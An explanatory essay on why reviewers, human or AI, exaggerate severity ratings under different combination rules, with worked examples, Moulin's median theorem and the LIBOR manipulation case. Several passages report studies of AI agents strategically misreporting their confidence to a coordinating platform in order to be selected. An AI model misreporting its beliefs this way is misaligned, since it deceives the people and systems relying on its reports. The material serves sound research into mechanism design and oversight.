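# Why Reviewers Exaggerate Severity When They Know How Their Flags Are Combined

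## What is severity inflation, and when is it strategic?

Severity inflation is reporting a problem as more serious than one believes it to be. Severity deflation is reporting it as less serious, and exaggeration covers both. A reviewer is any person or AI system that examines something and reports how serious its problems are. Exaggeration can become an issue when several reviewers' judgements must be combined into one decision, as when physicians examine a trainee, scientists score research proposals, or AI systems inspect a change to a program. If a reviewer knows the formula that will combine the ratings, a dishonest rating may serve that reviewer better than an honest one.

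The definition compares a reviewer's belief, which is the severity they think is right, with their report, which is the severity they submit. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this distinction in a team of AI agents. Each agent privately estimates the chance that its contribution is relevant, then sends a confidence figure to the coordinating platform, which sees only that figure. Similarly, anyone who reads a review panel's ratings sees the reviewers' reports but not their beliefs.

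### Flags and severity scales

A flag is a report that a problem exists, usually with a severity rating. In automated code review, a language model reads a proposed change to a program and flags problems in it. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines a finding in this setting as a file, a range of lines, a type of problem, a description and one of four severities: critical, high, medium or low. Severities have to be converted to numbers before they can be added up. When the study scores the models, a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one and eight times as much as a low one.

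Software security has a finer scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains that an assessor answers eight set questions, including what privileges an attacker needs and how badly the flaw exposes confidential data, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and anything above that as critical. In one real case, changing a single answer moved the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to move a flaw to a different level.

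On some scales, a low score indicates severe problems. An examiner who unfairly gives a candidate a low mark is inflating the severity of the candidate's faults. Similarly, a high credit rating means that a borrower will very probably repay, so an agency that awards a better rating than it believes in is understating risk. What bankers call an inflated rating is therefore severity deflation. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes another example of severity deflation, collusion rings in which scientists arrange to review one another's papers and promise to be lenient.

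### From several ratings to one decision

A combination rule is the formula that turns several reports into one score or decision. The most familiar is the mean, as when a teacher averages classmates' marks on an essay. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. Diving competitions use versions of it, and *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) tried it on the scores of 119 research proposals, each with six to eight reviewers.

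The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two when their number is even. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses it for a panel of four AI judges. On one submission, the judges' rulings implied chances of 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75, so the panel's verdict was 0.65. What a panel combines can matter as much as the formula it uses. Each ruling consisted of two figures, a difficulty and a modifier, and an earlier version of the panel took the median of each figure separately. The two procedures gave different results on 307 of 378 rulings.

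Other rules produce an action instead of a score. A k-of-n threshold triggers the action when at least k of the n reviewers raise a flag. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes such a rule in PACES, the clinical examination for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the United Kingdom, in the early 2000s. Ten examiners gave each candidate fourteen marks between 1 (Clear Fail) and 4 (Clear Pass). The pass mark was 41 out of 56, which is equivalent to setting a minimum mean mark. But three Clear Fails from three different examiners failed the candidate whatever the total.

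When k is one, a single flag is enough. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends that several independent AI reviewers agree before a change to a program goes through, which means that one objection stops it. Such a rule depends heavily on one reviewer's judgement even when every reviewer is honest. Similarly, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* split each proposal's scores into two halves and found that the rankings from the two halves disagreed far more under the maximum, the closest numerical equivalent of this rule, than under the mean.

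Top-K selection gives attention or influence only to the K reports with the highest ratings. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, six agents submit confidence figures and the two with the highest figures go forward. A security team does the same when it has time for only ten bug reports and opens the ten marked most severe. Under top-K selection, reviewers may be rating different problems, so their flags compete for a place among the K.

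### Three causes of an overstated rating

A rating can be too high, or look too high to a colleague, without being inflated in the strict sense, because the reviewer may hold a different view or a stricter standard. British medical examiners call colleagues who fail most candidates hawks and those who pass most doves. In the PACES exam, two examiners watched every encounter together and marked it without conferring, which allowed McManus and colleagues to measure differences in strictness. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, these differences accounted for 12% of the variance that the model attributed to candidates, stations and examiners. Correcting for them would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates.

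AI reviewers differ at least as widely. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. On a panel that requires unanimous approval, the strictest of those models would block more than half of the correct designs, even while judging in good faith. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI judges marked the same 977 Brazilian exam essays, and the harshest and mildest differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all twelve correlated about equally well with human marks, and none had anything to gain from the result.

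Strictness need not be uniform either. When Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine recent models with human raters of hate speech, the models set a much higher bar than people did for calling a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. (Specialists in educational measurement call a rater's strictness "severity", which is a different thing from the seriousness of a problem.)

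The second cause is miscalibration. Shah (2022), in *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review*, also uses the word for strict and lenient raters. In a narrower sense, it means that a reviewer's ratings don't match an external standard, such as a written definition of the scale or an outcome that later becomes known. CVSS provides such a definition. Feng and colleagues had eight language models, most of them older, score 240 bug reports for which the vendor and reporter had agreed on a score. The models scored at least 45% of the reports too high under every prompting method, and 91% in the worst case. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

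The models reported their actual conclusions, but those conclusions were wrong in a consistent way. The models treated harm that a flaw could lead to as harm that the report had demonstrated, and they assumed the worst case where the report had gaps. One plausible route of attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score needs evidence that no worse route exists, which bug reports seldom contain.

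The third cause is strategy. The reviewer's belief may be sound, but the reviewer submits a different number to influence the outcome. Only this cause responds to a change of combination rule, because a strategic reviewer has a reason to report differently once the rule stops rewarding exaggeration. A hawk gives the same mark whether the examiners' marks go into a mean or a median, and a model that misreads a bug report misreads it under either. A new rule may limit the damage from those ratings, but strictness and miscalibration themselves need other treatment. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing hawks with doves, and Sunkavalli found that calibrating a judge against 30 to 100 human-marked essays removes most of the error that calibration can remove.

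A single high rating doesn't show whether the reviewer believed it or exaggerated on purpose. In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of Little CMS, an open-source colour-management library, describes planting a code comment that suggested a possible overflow where none could occur. Within days, reports of a "high importance vulnerability" arrived. The senders may have believed an AI tool that relied on the comment, or they may have wanted a reward or credit and not cared whether the flaw was real. The reports would look the same either way. *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched*, a blog post on bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws), complains of inflated severity but concedes that many of the reporters honestly disagree with the maintainer about what is in scope.

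More ratings from the same reviewer are of limited help. Shah remarks that a reviewer who gives low scores to all three papers they read may be strict, or the papers may have been weak. A cleaner method is to hold the reviewer's belief fixed and vary the payoffs for reporting it. Zhou and colleagues do this with AI agents. They freeze each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then ask for a new report under different payoffs, with a neutral request as the control. When beliefs can't be held fixed, statistical tests can sometimes be used instead. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) tests whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than would be expected by chance. The test can detect strategic behavior in a group of reviewers but does not identify the individuals responsible.

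### What a reviewer may want, and needs to know

A strategic reviewer wants a particular outcome, and the simplest is a final score that matches what the reviewer sincerely believes is right. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine an evaluator who thinks an AI system's answer deserves 3 out of 10, expects two others to give it 6, and exaggerates by submitting 0 to pull the average down toward 3.

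Other reviewers care about the resulting action and hardly at all about the number. An examiner who thinks a candidate would endanger patients wants a fail, and if the pass mark is 41, a total of 40 fails the candidate just as a total of 20 does. Still others want attention for their own flag. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, an agent that the platform selects gains exposure, credit or influence over the decision. Bug bounty reporters also have a financial incentive, since their rewards typically grow with severity.

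The last motive is to gain an advantage over a competitor. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys settings in which the competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. Scientific conferences come close to this, because many reviewers are also authors and the number of accepted papers is roughly fixed in advance. A reviewer can want to beat a rival regardless of what they think of the rival's work.

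How much a reviewer must know to exaggerate strategically depends on the rule for combining reviews. When scores are averaged, a reviewer competing with the people under review needs to know almost nothing. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to give every rival the lowest possible score, however good the reviewer's own work is. Reviewers who submit rankings need to know more. In their example, five people submit one work each and rank three of the others. No fixed way of reordering the true ranking beats honesty for every position the reviewer's own work might hold, so a strategic reviewer has to judge how that work compares with the others.

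A reviewer who wants the score to land near their own belief must guess whether the other ratings will fall above or below it. If the others may exaggerate too, the guess must account for that, and a reviewer who rates lower to offset the others' expected inflation is counter-exaggerating. Under a threshold, reviewers need to know whether they are pivotal, meaning that their own report changes the decision given what the others report. Under top-K selection, they need to know roughly where the cut-off will fall. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the incentive to exaggerate may weaken when people do not know the rule or each other's preferences, but that a designer often cannot keep them from knowing.

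### Single-peaked preferences and a running example

Theorists usually begin with reviewers of the first kind. A reviewer has single-peaked preferences if they have one ideal result and like other results less the further they lie from it on either side. A reviewer who would welcome either the lowest or the highest severity rating, but dislikes everything in between, does not have single-peaked preferences. A rule is strategy-proof if no reviewer can gain by misreporting their belief, whatever the others report. The classic result, from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), gives the median a central place among strategy-proof rules for people with single-peaked preferences.

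It matters where the peak lies. Conitzer and colleagues add the condition that the reviewer's only goal is to bring the median closer to the reviewer's true rating. A competitor's preferences also have a single peak, but it is at the bottom of the scale, far from what the competitor believes about the work.

Suppose five reviewers believe a finding's severity is 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10. If they all report what they believe, the mean is 5.2 and the median is 5. The spread is ordinary disagreement, and all five scores count as medium on the CVSS scale. Suppose also that each reviewer wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own belief. The reviewer at 4 finds both results too high, and the two at 6 find both too low. The two at 5 are satisfied with the median but find the mean 0.2 too high. Every report moves the mean, so reviewers can bring it closer to their own beliefs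 by exaggerating. None of the five can gain by exaggerating if the median is used.

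## Why does averaging reward exaggeration?

Averaging lets every reviewer move the result by a predictable amount. On a panel of n reviewers, adding one point to one report raises the mean by 1/n of a point, so a reviewer who wants to raise the mean by a full point has to add n points.

The same arithmetic gives the best report exactly. Let t be the result the reviewer would most like. The mean equals t only if all the reports add up to n × t, and the other reviewers' reports already make up part of that total. The reviewer supplies the rest:

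best report = n × t − sum of the other reports

If the report needed to bring the mean to t lies beyond an end of the scale, the reviewer reports that end, which brings the mean as close to t as the scale allows. A reviewer who doesn't know the other reports can use a forecast of their sum instead.

The formula can also be written as t plus (n − 1) times the gap between t and the average of the other reports. Honesty is best only when that gap is zero, so ordinary disagreement creates an incentive to exaggerate. A reviewer who stands one point above the others' average should exaggerate by four points on a panel of five and by nineteen on a panel of twenty, which is more than a scale from 0 to 10 allows. However, the same exaggeration moves the mean less on a larger panel. Reporting 10 instead of 6 raises the mean of five reports by 0.8 and the mean of twenty by only 0.2. If exaggeration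 has a drawback, such as a risk to the reviewer's reputation, a large panel may discourage it even though the formula gives a larger optimal exaggeration.

### How five moderate reviewers reach the extremes

The same five reviewers believe 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and each wants the score to match their own belief. One who believes 6 sees that the other four reports add up to 20, and so reports 5 × 6 − 20 = 10. This raises the mean from 5.2 to 6.

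A mean of 6 is two points too high for the reviewer who believes 4. The other reports now add up to 26, so this reviewer would need to report 5 × 4 − 26 = −6 to bring the mean down to 4. The scale stops at 0, and a report of 0 brings the mean back to 5.2. The second reviewer who believes 6 then exaggerates upward as the first one did, and one of the reviewers who believe 5 responds.

| Move | Reports, in order of belief | Mean |
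|---|---|---|
| All five report honestly | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.2 |
| One reviewer who believes 6 reports 10 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6.0 |
| The reviewer who believes 4 reports 0 | 0, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 5.2 |
| The other reviewer who believes 6 reports 10 | 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 6.0 |
| One reviewer who believes 5 reports 0 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5.0 |

The process stops here because no reviewer can gain by changing only their own report. The two who believe 5 have the mean they want. The one who believes 4 would like a lower mean but is already reporting 0, and the two who believe 6 would like a higher one but are already reporting 10.

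The last move in the table mostly counters the other reviewers' exaggeration. If the other four had been honest, this reviewer could have brought the mean down to 5 by reporting 4. The reviewer went four points lower to offset what the rest of the panel had added.

The final score has barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.0, but the individual reports have become almost useless. All five reviewers thought the problem was of medium severity, yet two gave it the lowest possible score and two gave it the highest. Two reviewers with the same belief submitted 0 and 5. Beliefs of 4.9, 5, 5, 5.1 and 5.1 would lead to the same five reports, and so would beliefs of 1, 5, 5, 9 and 9. A reader therefore cannot tell from the reports whether the panel nearly agreed or was deeply divided.

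Exaggeration can also move the average away from its honest value. Suppose three reviewers believe a problem rates 4 and two believe it rates 10. Honest reports average 6.4. The two who believe 10 are already at the top of the scale and can't exaggerate, but the other three can report 0, which lowers the mean to 4.0, exactly the score they want. This puts reviewers who sincerely think a problem deserves the maximum rating at a disadvantage.

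The statistician Francis Galton objected to averaging long before anyone modelled it as a game, in *One Vote, One Value*, a 1907 letter to *Nature*. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, gives his two examples, a jury assessing damages and a committee settling on a sum of money. Galton thought each member should have equal authority, but the average, as Pearson quotes him, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness." A report's pull on the mean is exactly proportional to its distance from the average of the others. If four reports average 5, adding a fifth report of 6 raises the mean by 0.2, while adding a report of 10 raises it by 1.0. Galton preferred the median. His cranks may have been sincere, but a reviewer who only pretends to hold an extreme view gets the same extra power.

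### When reviewers hold different pieces of the evidence

In the example, the reviewers see one another's reports and each trusts only their own opinion. Real panels often divide the work, so each member knows something the others don't. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) analyses such a panel. One of its illustrations is a university committee deciding how hard to pursue a job candidate. One member looks into the candidate's research, another into teaching, and so on. Each gives a rating, and the chair has to average the ratings without discounting any that look inflated.

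Each member privately learns the true rating on one aspect, which economists call a signal. Everyone agrees that the result should reflect the average of all the signals, but each member also has a bias, a fixed amount by which they want it to be above or below that average. Everyone knows everyone else's bias. A member's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their ideal. The members report at the same time, and misreporting carries no penalty.

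A member's best report can be derived as before. The member wants the average report to equal the average signal plus their own bias, k. Multiplying through by n gives

best report = own signal + n × k + the total by which the others are expected to understate

Rausser and colleagues call the second term exaggeration and the third counter-exaggeration. The third term is negative if the member expects the others to overstate. On a panel of five, a member who wants the result half a point too high adds 2.5 points to their report. If they expect the other four to understate by 3 points in total, they add another 3. The amount added doesn't depend on the member's signal, except where the report would run off the scale. An unbiased member reports honestly if they expect the others' exaggerations to cancel out, so in this model exaggeration comes from differences in aims rather than in information.

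If members could report any number at all, this panel could never settle on a set of reports. The formula would require the panel's total exaggeration to equal n times the first member's bias, and also n times the second's, and so on for every member. When the biases differ, no total satisfies all of these conditions, so whatever the members report, at least one of them wants to go further.

Limits end the contest by blocking some of the exaggeration. If two members with different biases could always report what they wanted, their conditions would still contradict each other. So in a stable outcome, at most one member can always report what they want, and the limits constrain each of the others for at least some signals.

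A panel of three shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each member's signal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, reports use the same range, and the members' biases are +0.6, 0 and −0.6. Under the formulas of Rausser and colleagues, the upward-biased member adds 6 points to their signal. Only 1.8 of these points come from the bias itself. The other 4.2 offset what the downward-biased member is expected to subtract, and that member reasons the same way in the opposite direction. The unbiased member reports honestly.

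The upward-biased member therefore reports 10 whenever their signal is above 4, which happens 60% of the time. Signals of 4.1 and 9.9 produce the same report, so the difference between them is lost. The harm comes from this bunching of reports at the ends of the scale. Misreporting alone does no harm here, because the other members know how much each colleague adds and can allow for it.

On average, the two biases cancel out and the result is correct, but in any single case the result typically misses the true average by about 0.9 points, which is more than either bias. All three members, including the two who exaggerate, would do better if everyone were honest, but a biased member who became honest alone would do even worse than they do now.

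In the symmetric panels that Rausser and colleagues study, narrowing the scale never helps, even though it rules out the most extreme reports. If the three members could report anything from −5 to 15, each biased member would exaggerate by 5 points more, the two increases would cancel out, and the result would be the same in every case. If they could report only from 2 to 8, even the unbiased member would have to misreport a signal of 1 or 9, and all three would lose equally. The scale should be at least as wide as the range of possible signals, and any extra width makes no difference. Rausser and colleagues contrast this result with earlier models by Kawamura and by Rosar, in which restricting reports can reduce the loss of information.

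Who gains depends on whose exaggeration the scale's limits block. A symmetric scale constrains members with extreme biases most, so they end up furthest from their ideal result and moderates do best. When the scale has a floor but no ceiling, the member with the largest upward bias does best and gets their ideal result on average. Every other member understates, even one whose bias is almost as large.

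The same pattern appears in the earlier example of five reviewers if we remove the ceiling of 10 but keep the floor of 0. The three who believe 4, 5 and 5 all report 0, the two who believe 6 report 15 each, and the mean is 6.0. Galton's jury has the same kind of scale, because damages cannot fall below zero but have no natural maximum. If the court averaged the jurors' figures, the juror who wanted the largest award could expect to get it.

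These results also matter for choosing a panel. On a symmetric scale, a larger bias on each side makes every member worse off. On a scale without a ceiling, Rausser and colleagues advise choosing new members whose biases are close to that of the most upward-biased existing member, because the harm comes from differences between members. They also find that adding a biased member who covers a neglected aspect of the question improves the decision, since a distorted report on that aspect is still more informative than no report.

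### Why trimming leaves the motive in place

Under a trimmed mean, an extreme report can move the result even when it is discarded, because it changes which other reports count. Suppose the five reviewers honestly report 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the rule drops the highest and the lowest. The remaining 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33. If one of the reviewers who believe 5 reports 0 instead, the rule discards the 0 but keeps the 4 it would otherwise have dropped, and the average of 4, 5 and 6 is 5.

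Trimming stops some attempts to raise the mean. If one of the two reviewers who believe 6 reports 10 while the rest are honest, the mean doesn't change, because the rule would have dropped one high report anyway. But if both report 8, the rule drops only one of the 8s, and the mean rises to 6.0.

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) therefore look for reports that no group of reviewers would want to change together. They prove that, unless the rule keeps only the median report, all reviewers except possibly one still report one end of the scale or the other. In the running example, the reports 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 remain stable when the rule drops the highest and lowest. Trimming more reports also moves the stable result away from the middle of the scale and towards the panel's median ideal. With ideals of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5, the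 stable result is 4.0 under the plain mean and 3.3 when the rule drops one report at each end.

They then tested the prediction on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the group's number was to their assigned ideal. Under the plain mean, votes were on average 20.3 points from the voter's ideal. Dropping the highest and lowest votes reduced this only to 19.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most votes under both rules were at the ends of the scale, although more students stayed in between than the theory predicts.

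The conditions favoured strategic voting, because the students knew one another's ideals, watched the votes change live and had many rounds to learn. The experimenters had also assigned the students' goals, so the result is better evidence of how people respond to the rule than of how readily an expert would misstate a professional judgement.

### LIBOR

The best documented evidence from professionals comes from LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark interest rate that determined the payments on trillions of dollars of financial contracts. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it judged it could borrow from other banks. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, had a panel of at least 40 banks and excluded the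 highest and lowest 15% of submissions.

Barclays sat on both panels, and its traders held contracts whose value rose or fell with the benchmark. Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, fined the bank £59.5 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) counts at least 173 requests to the bank's submitters for particular dollar rates between January 2005 and May 2009, as well as 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR. In February 2006, dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days on which the bank submitted rates.

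The traders understood how trimming worked. In February 2006, one asked for high submissions and hoped that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average. The FSA notes that this could still have affected the final rate. In March, another wanted a very low three-month rate, preferably low enough to be dropped, because the desk had about 80 billion dollars depending on it. The submitter replied to a colleague that he would go for 90, although he should have been posting 91. These figures stand for 4.90% and 4.91%, a difference of one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point.

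If Barclays was among the eight banks whose submissions were averaged, a one-basis-point change in its submission moved the benchmark by an eighth of a basis point. On 80 billion dollars over three months, that is worth roughly 250,000 dollars. Averaging had reduced the bank's influence, but the sums at stake were large enough that the remaining influence was still worth having.

The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent, and the rest were unclear. For 42 EURIBOR requests, 86% of the submissions were consistent. Some of those rates might have moved in the requested direction anyway, so the percentages alone don't prove that the requests worked. The submitters' statements are stronger evidence. One admitted moving submissions up or down by one or two basis points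 to comply, though another denied taking requests into account.

The ideal rate for a trader who profits from a higher rate is far above any honest estimate, so the best-report formula would give an enormous exaggeration. The admitted shading was tiny by comparison. One plausible reason is that the theory assumes misreporting has no consequences for the person doing it, whereas any subscriber to the data could see each bank's daily submissions. The submitter who admitted shading thought that Barclays could still have raised money at the rates he gave. Such small distortions are much harder to detect than a row of zeros and tens.

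Traders also worked around the trimming by recruiting other banks. Between February 2006 and October 2007, Barclays traders made at least 63 requests to traders elsewhere, nearly all of them about EURIBOR. One Barclays trader spent months arranging low submissions for one day in March 2007 and afterwards told a trader at another bank that "the trick is you must not do this alone". This is the kind of coalition described in the theorem of Louis and colleagues.

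Barclays had a second motive, unrelated to averaging. During the financial crisis, a high submission suggested that a bank was having trouble borrowing, and journalists had noticed that Barclays' submissions were high. Managers told the submitters to lower them. On 29 November 2007, a submitter planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollars, 20 basis points above the next highest bank. After a conference call, Barclays submitted 5.30% instead. No other bank was above either figure, so the change could not have affected the trimmed mean. This was like a reviewer understating severity to protect their own image. A different combination rule would not have removed this motive as long as individual submissions were public.

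## Which combination rules remove the incentive, and on what assumptions?

The median, Galton's alternative to averaging, gives reviewers no reason to exaggerate as long as each wants the result to be close to their own belief. In the running example, the honest reports are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the median is 5. If a reviewer who believes the severity is 6 reports 10, the sorted reports are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, and the median is still 5, although the same exaggeration raised the mean.

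### Why exaggeration fails under the median

*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) gives the general argument for why reviewers on a panel with an odd number of members gain nothing by exaggerating when the result is the median of their reports. If a reviewer believes the severity is above the median, any other report above the median leaves the result unchanged, and a report below it can only pull the result down, away from what the reviewer wants. The same reasoning applies in the other direction to a reviewer whose belief is below the median. A reviewer whose belief equals the median already has the ideal result.

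The other reports also set a range within which a reviewer can move the median. The reviewer who believes 4 faces reports of 5, 5, 6 and 6, whose middle two are 5 and 6. Any report below 5 gives a median of 5, any report above 6 gives 6, and any report in between becomes the median. An honest report of 4 therefore gives 5, the closest to 4 that this reviewer can get. A reviewer who believes 6 faces reports of 4, 5, 5 and 6. The middle two are both 5, so the median is 5 whatever this reviewer reports.

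The argument holds whether or not the other reports are honest, so a reviewer doesn't need to predict them and has no reason to exaggerate to offset other reviewers' exaggeration.

However, the median rewards honesty only weakly. The reviewer who believes 6 loses nothing by reporting 10 in this case. Exaggerating is risky only when the reviewer doesn't know what the others will report. If the others reported 5, 5, 8 and 9, a report of 10 would make the median 8, while an honest 6 would make it 6. An honest report is never worse than a dishonest one, but a reviewer who is sure of having no influence has no reason to report carefully.

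When a panel has an even number of members, reviewers can manipulate the midpoint of the middle two reports. If four reviewers believe 4, 5, 6 and 6, honest reports give 5.5, but the reviewer who believes 5 can bring the result down to 5 by reporting 4. Always taking the lower of the middle two reports, or always taking the higher, restores strategy-proofness.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

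The median belongs to a larger family of rules. Moulin showed that an organiser can add fixed votes to the reviewers' reports, take the median of the whole set, and still have a strategy-proof rule. The organiser chooses these votes, which later writers call phantoms, before seeing the reports.

Moulin's theorem covers rules that treat all reviewers alike and never give a result below the lowest report or above the highest. Such a rule for n reviewers is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences if and only if it is the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms. Without the condition on the range, the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms, which permits rules such as a cap on the final score. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves that these results hold for any set of two or more points on a line, so they cover a scale with only four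 levels, from low to critical.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives an argument that explains why a few fixed numbers are enough to describe every such rule. Suppose a reviewer believes 4 and the result is 5. If some other report would lower the result, some reviewers with that belief would gain by submitting it. This is true even if the result would fall below 4, because single-peaked preferences need not be symmetrical and a reviewer may mind overstatement much more than understatement. A strategy-proof rule allows no such gains, so the result would stay the same if a reviewer whose belief is below it reported 0, or if one whose belief is above it reported 10.

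If the result differs from every report, all the reports can therefore become 0 or 10 without changing the result. Since the rule treats reviewers alike, only the number of tens matters. Five reviewers can submit from zero to five tens, so six numbers, the results for each possible count, describe the rule. These are the n + 1 phantoms. They also determine the result when it equals somebody's report. The condition on the range fixes two of them, because five zeros must give 0 and five tens must give 10, which leaves four.

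Different phantoms produce quite different rules on a panel of five:

| Phantoms | What the rule does | Result for 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | Takes the median report | 5 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | Takes the second-highest report | 6 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Takes the highest report | 6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Keeps a default of 3 unless all reports lie on the same side of it | 4 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Takes the median of the reports and evenly spaced phantoms | 5 |

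If every phantom is at one end of the scale or the other, the result is always the report at a fixed position in the sorted list. Dietrich and List (2026) call these quantile rules in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Even the maximum is strategy-proof for reviewers who want the score to match their belief. Reviewers below the highest report can't lower the result, and the reviewer who gave the highest report already has the score they want. The drawback is that one honest mistake can decide the outcome.

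Dietrich and List cite a result by Kilinc that a suitably chosen quantile outperforms the median when judges tend to err in one direction. The language models that scored most low-severity bug reports too high erred in this way, so a team that relied on them might use the second-lowest score instead of the middle one. This would correct for miscalibration without rewarding exaggeration, as long as the team chose which position to use before it saw the scores.

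### The stable result of averaging is also a median

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that averaging has exactly one stable result when reviewers know one another's ideals. If n reviewers have equal weight, that result is the median of their ideals and n − 1 evenly spaced fixed values, called phantoms. This explains why the escalation in the previous section ended with a mean of 5.0, which is the median of the reviewers' beliefs (4, 5, 5, 6 and 6) and the phantoms (2, 4, 6 and 8).

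The phantoms come from the extreme reports. In a stable outcome, everyone who wants a higher result reports 10 and everyone who wants a lower one reports 0. If all five reviewers do this, the mean can only be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the number of tens. The mean can fall between these values only if some reviewer reports a number other than 0 or 10, which happens only when the result is already that reviewer's ideal.

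An organiser could therefore announce the rule with evenly spaced phantoms and get the same score from honest reports as averaging produces from exaggerated ones. Economists call the general idea the revelation principle. For any rule that invites manipulation, there is another with the manipulation built into its calculation, so participants can report honestly. The organiser would also learn what the reviewers believe, which the zeros and tens hide under averaging.

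Renault and Trannoy also calculate how far the strategic average can lie from the honest one on a large panel. If the honest average is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the strategic average lies between about 2.9 and 7.1. The upper limit holds because, in a stable outcome, the strategic average can reach 7.1 only if about 71% of reviewers believe the severity is at least 7.1. The honest average is then at least about 5, even if all the other reviewers believe the severity is 0.

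More generally, if μ is the honest average on a scale from 0 to 1, the strategic average lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. Renault and Trannoy's formula allows a gap of 0.25 between the two averages when μ is one quarter, though they put the largest possible gap at about 0.21, which is correct when μ is one half. Suppose half the reviewers believe 0 and half believe 5 on the ten-point scale, so the honest average is 2.5. Those who believe 0 can't report anything lower, but those who believe 5 can all report 10, which raises the average to 5.

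The median can miss the honest average by more than the strategic average can. If the honest average is 5, the median could be almost anything from 0 to 10. Renault and Trannoy find that the strategic average has the narrower range of possible values whenever the honest average is between 2.5 and 7.5. Outside those limits, neither rule is clearly better. The comparison assumes the organiser knows nothing about the spread of beliefs, and in particular cases the median can be closer even within those limits. In one of their examples, converted to the ten-point scale, 60% of reviewers hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other 40% believe 4. The honest average is 2.8, the median 3.3 and the strategic average 4.0.

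People don't always exaggerate as far as the theory predicts. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which participants misrepresented their preferences only moderately, and the result lay between the honest and the strategic average. They also report behaviour consistent with the theory under the French training tax, which works like an average vote because firms choose which institutions receive their payments. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to a single institution, as strategic voters would, though convenience could also explain it. When people exaggerate less, averaging distorts the result less, but the organiser can no longer predict the result from the phantom formula.

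### What the median costs in accuracy

A combination rule should discourage exaggeration and also make good use of honest reports. Caragiannis and colleagues treat the panel as a random sample from a larger population of possible reviewers and evaluate how well each rule estimates that population's average belief. They use mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

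If beliefs follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the mean of n honest reports has an expected squared error of σ²/n. On a large panel, the median's error is about 57% larger (a factor of π/2), so a median of 157 reports is about as accurate as a mean of 100. On a panel of five, the median's error is only about 43% larger.

This comparison favours the mean, because it assumes that reviewers stay honest under a rule that rewards exaggeration. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate rule among those that are strategy-proof. When a panel has an even number of members and the distribution of beliefs is symmetrical, they find that a rule with one phantom anywhere on the scale and equal numbers of phantoms at the two ends is at least as accurate as taking the lower or the higher of the middle two reports. Suppose a panel of four has the single phantom at 5. If the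 middle two reports are 4 and 7, the result is 5. If they are 6 and 7, the result is 6, the report nearer the phantom.

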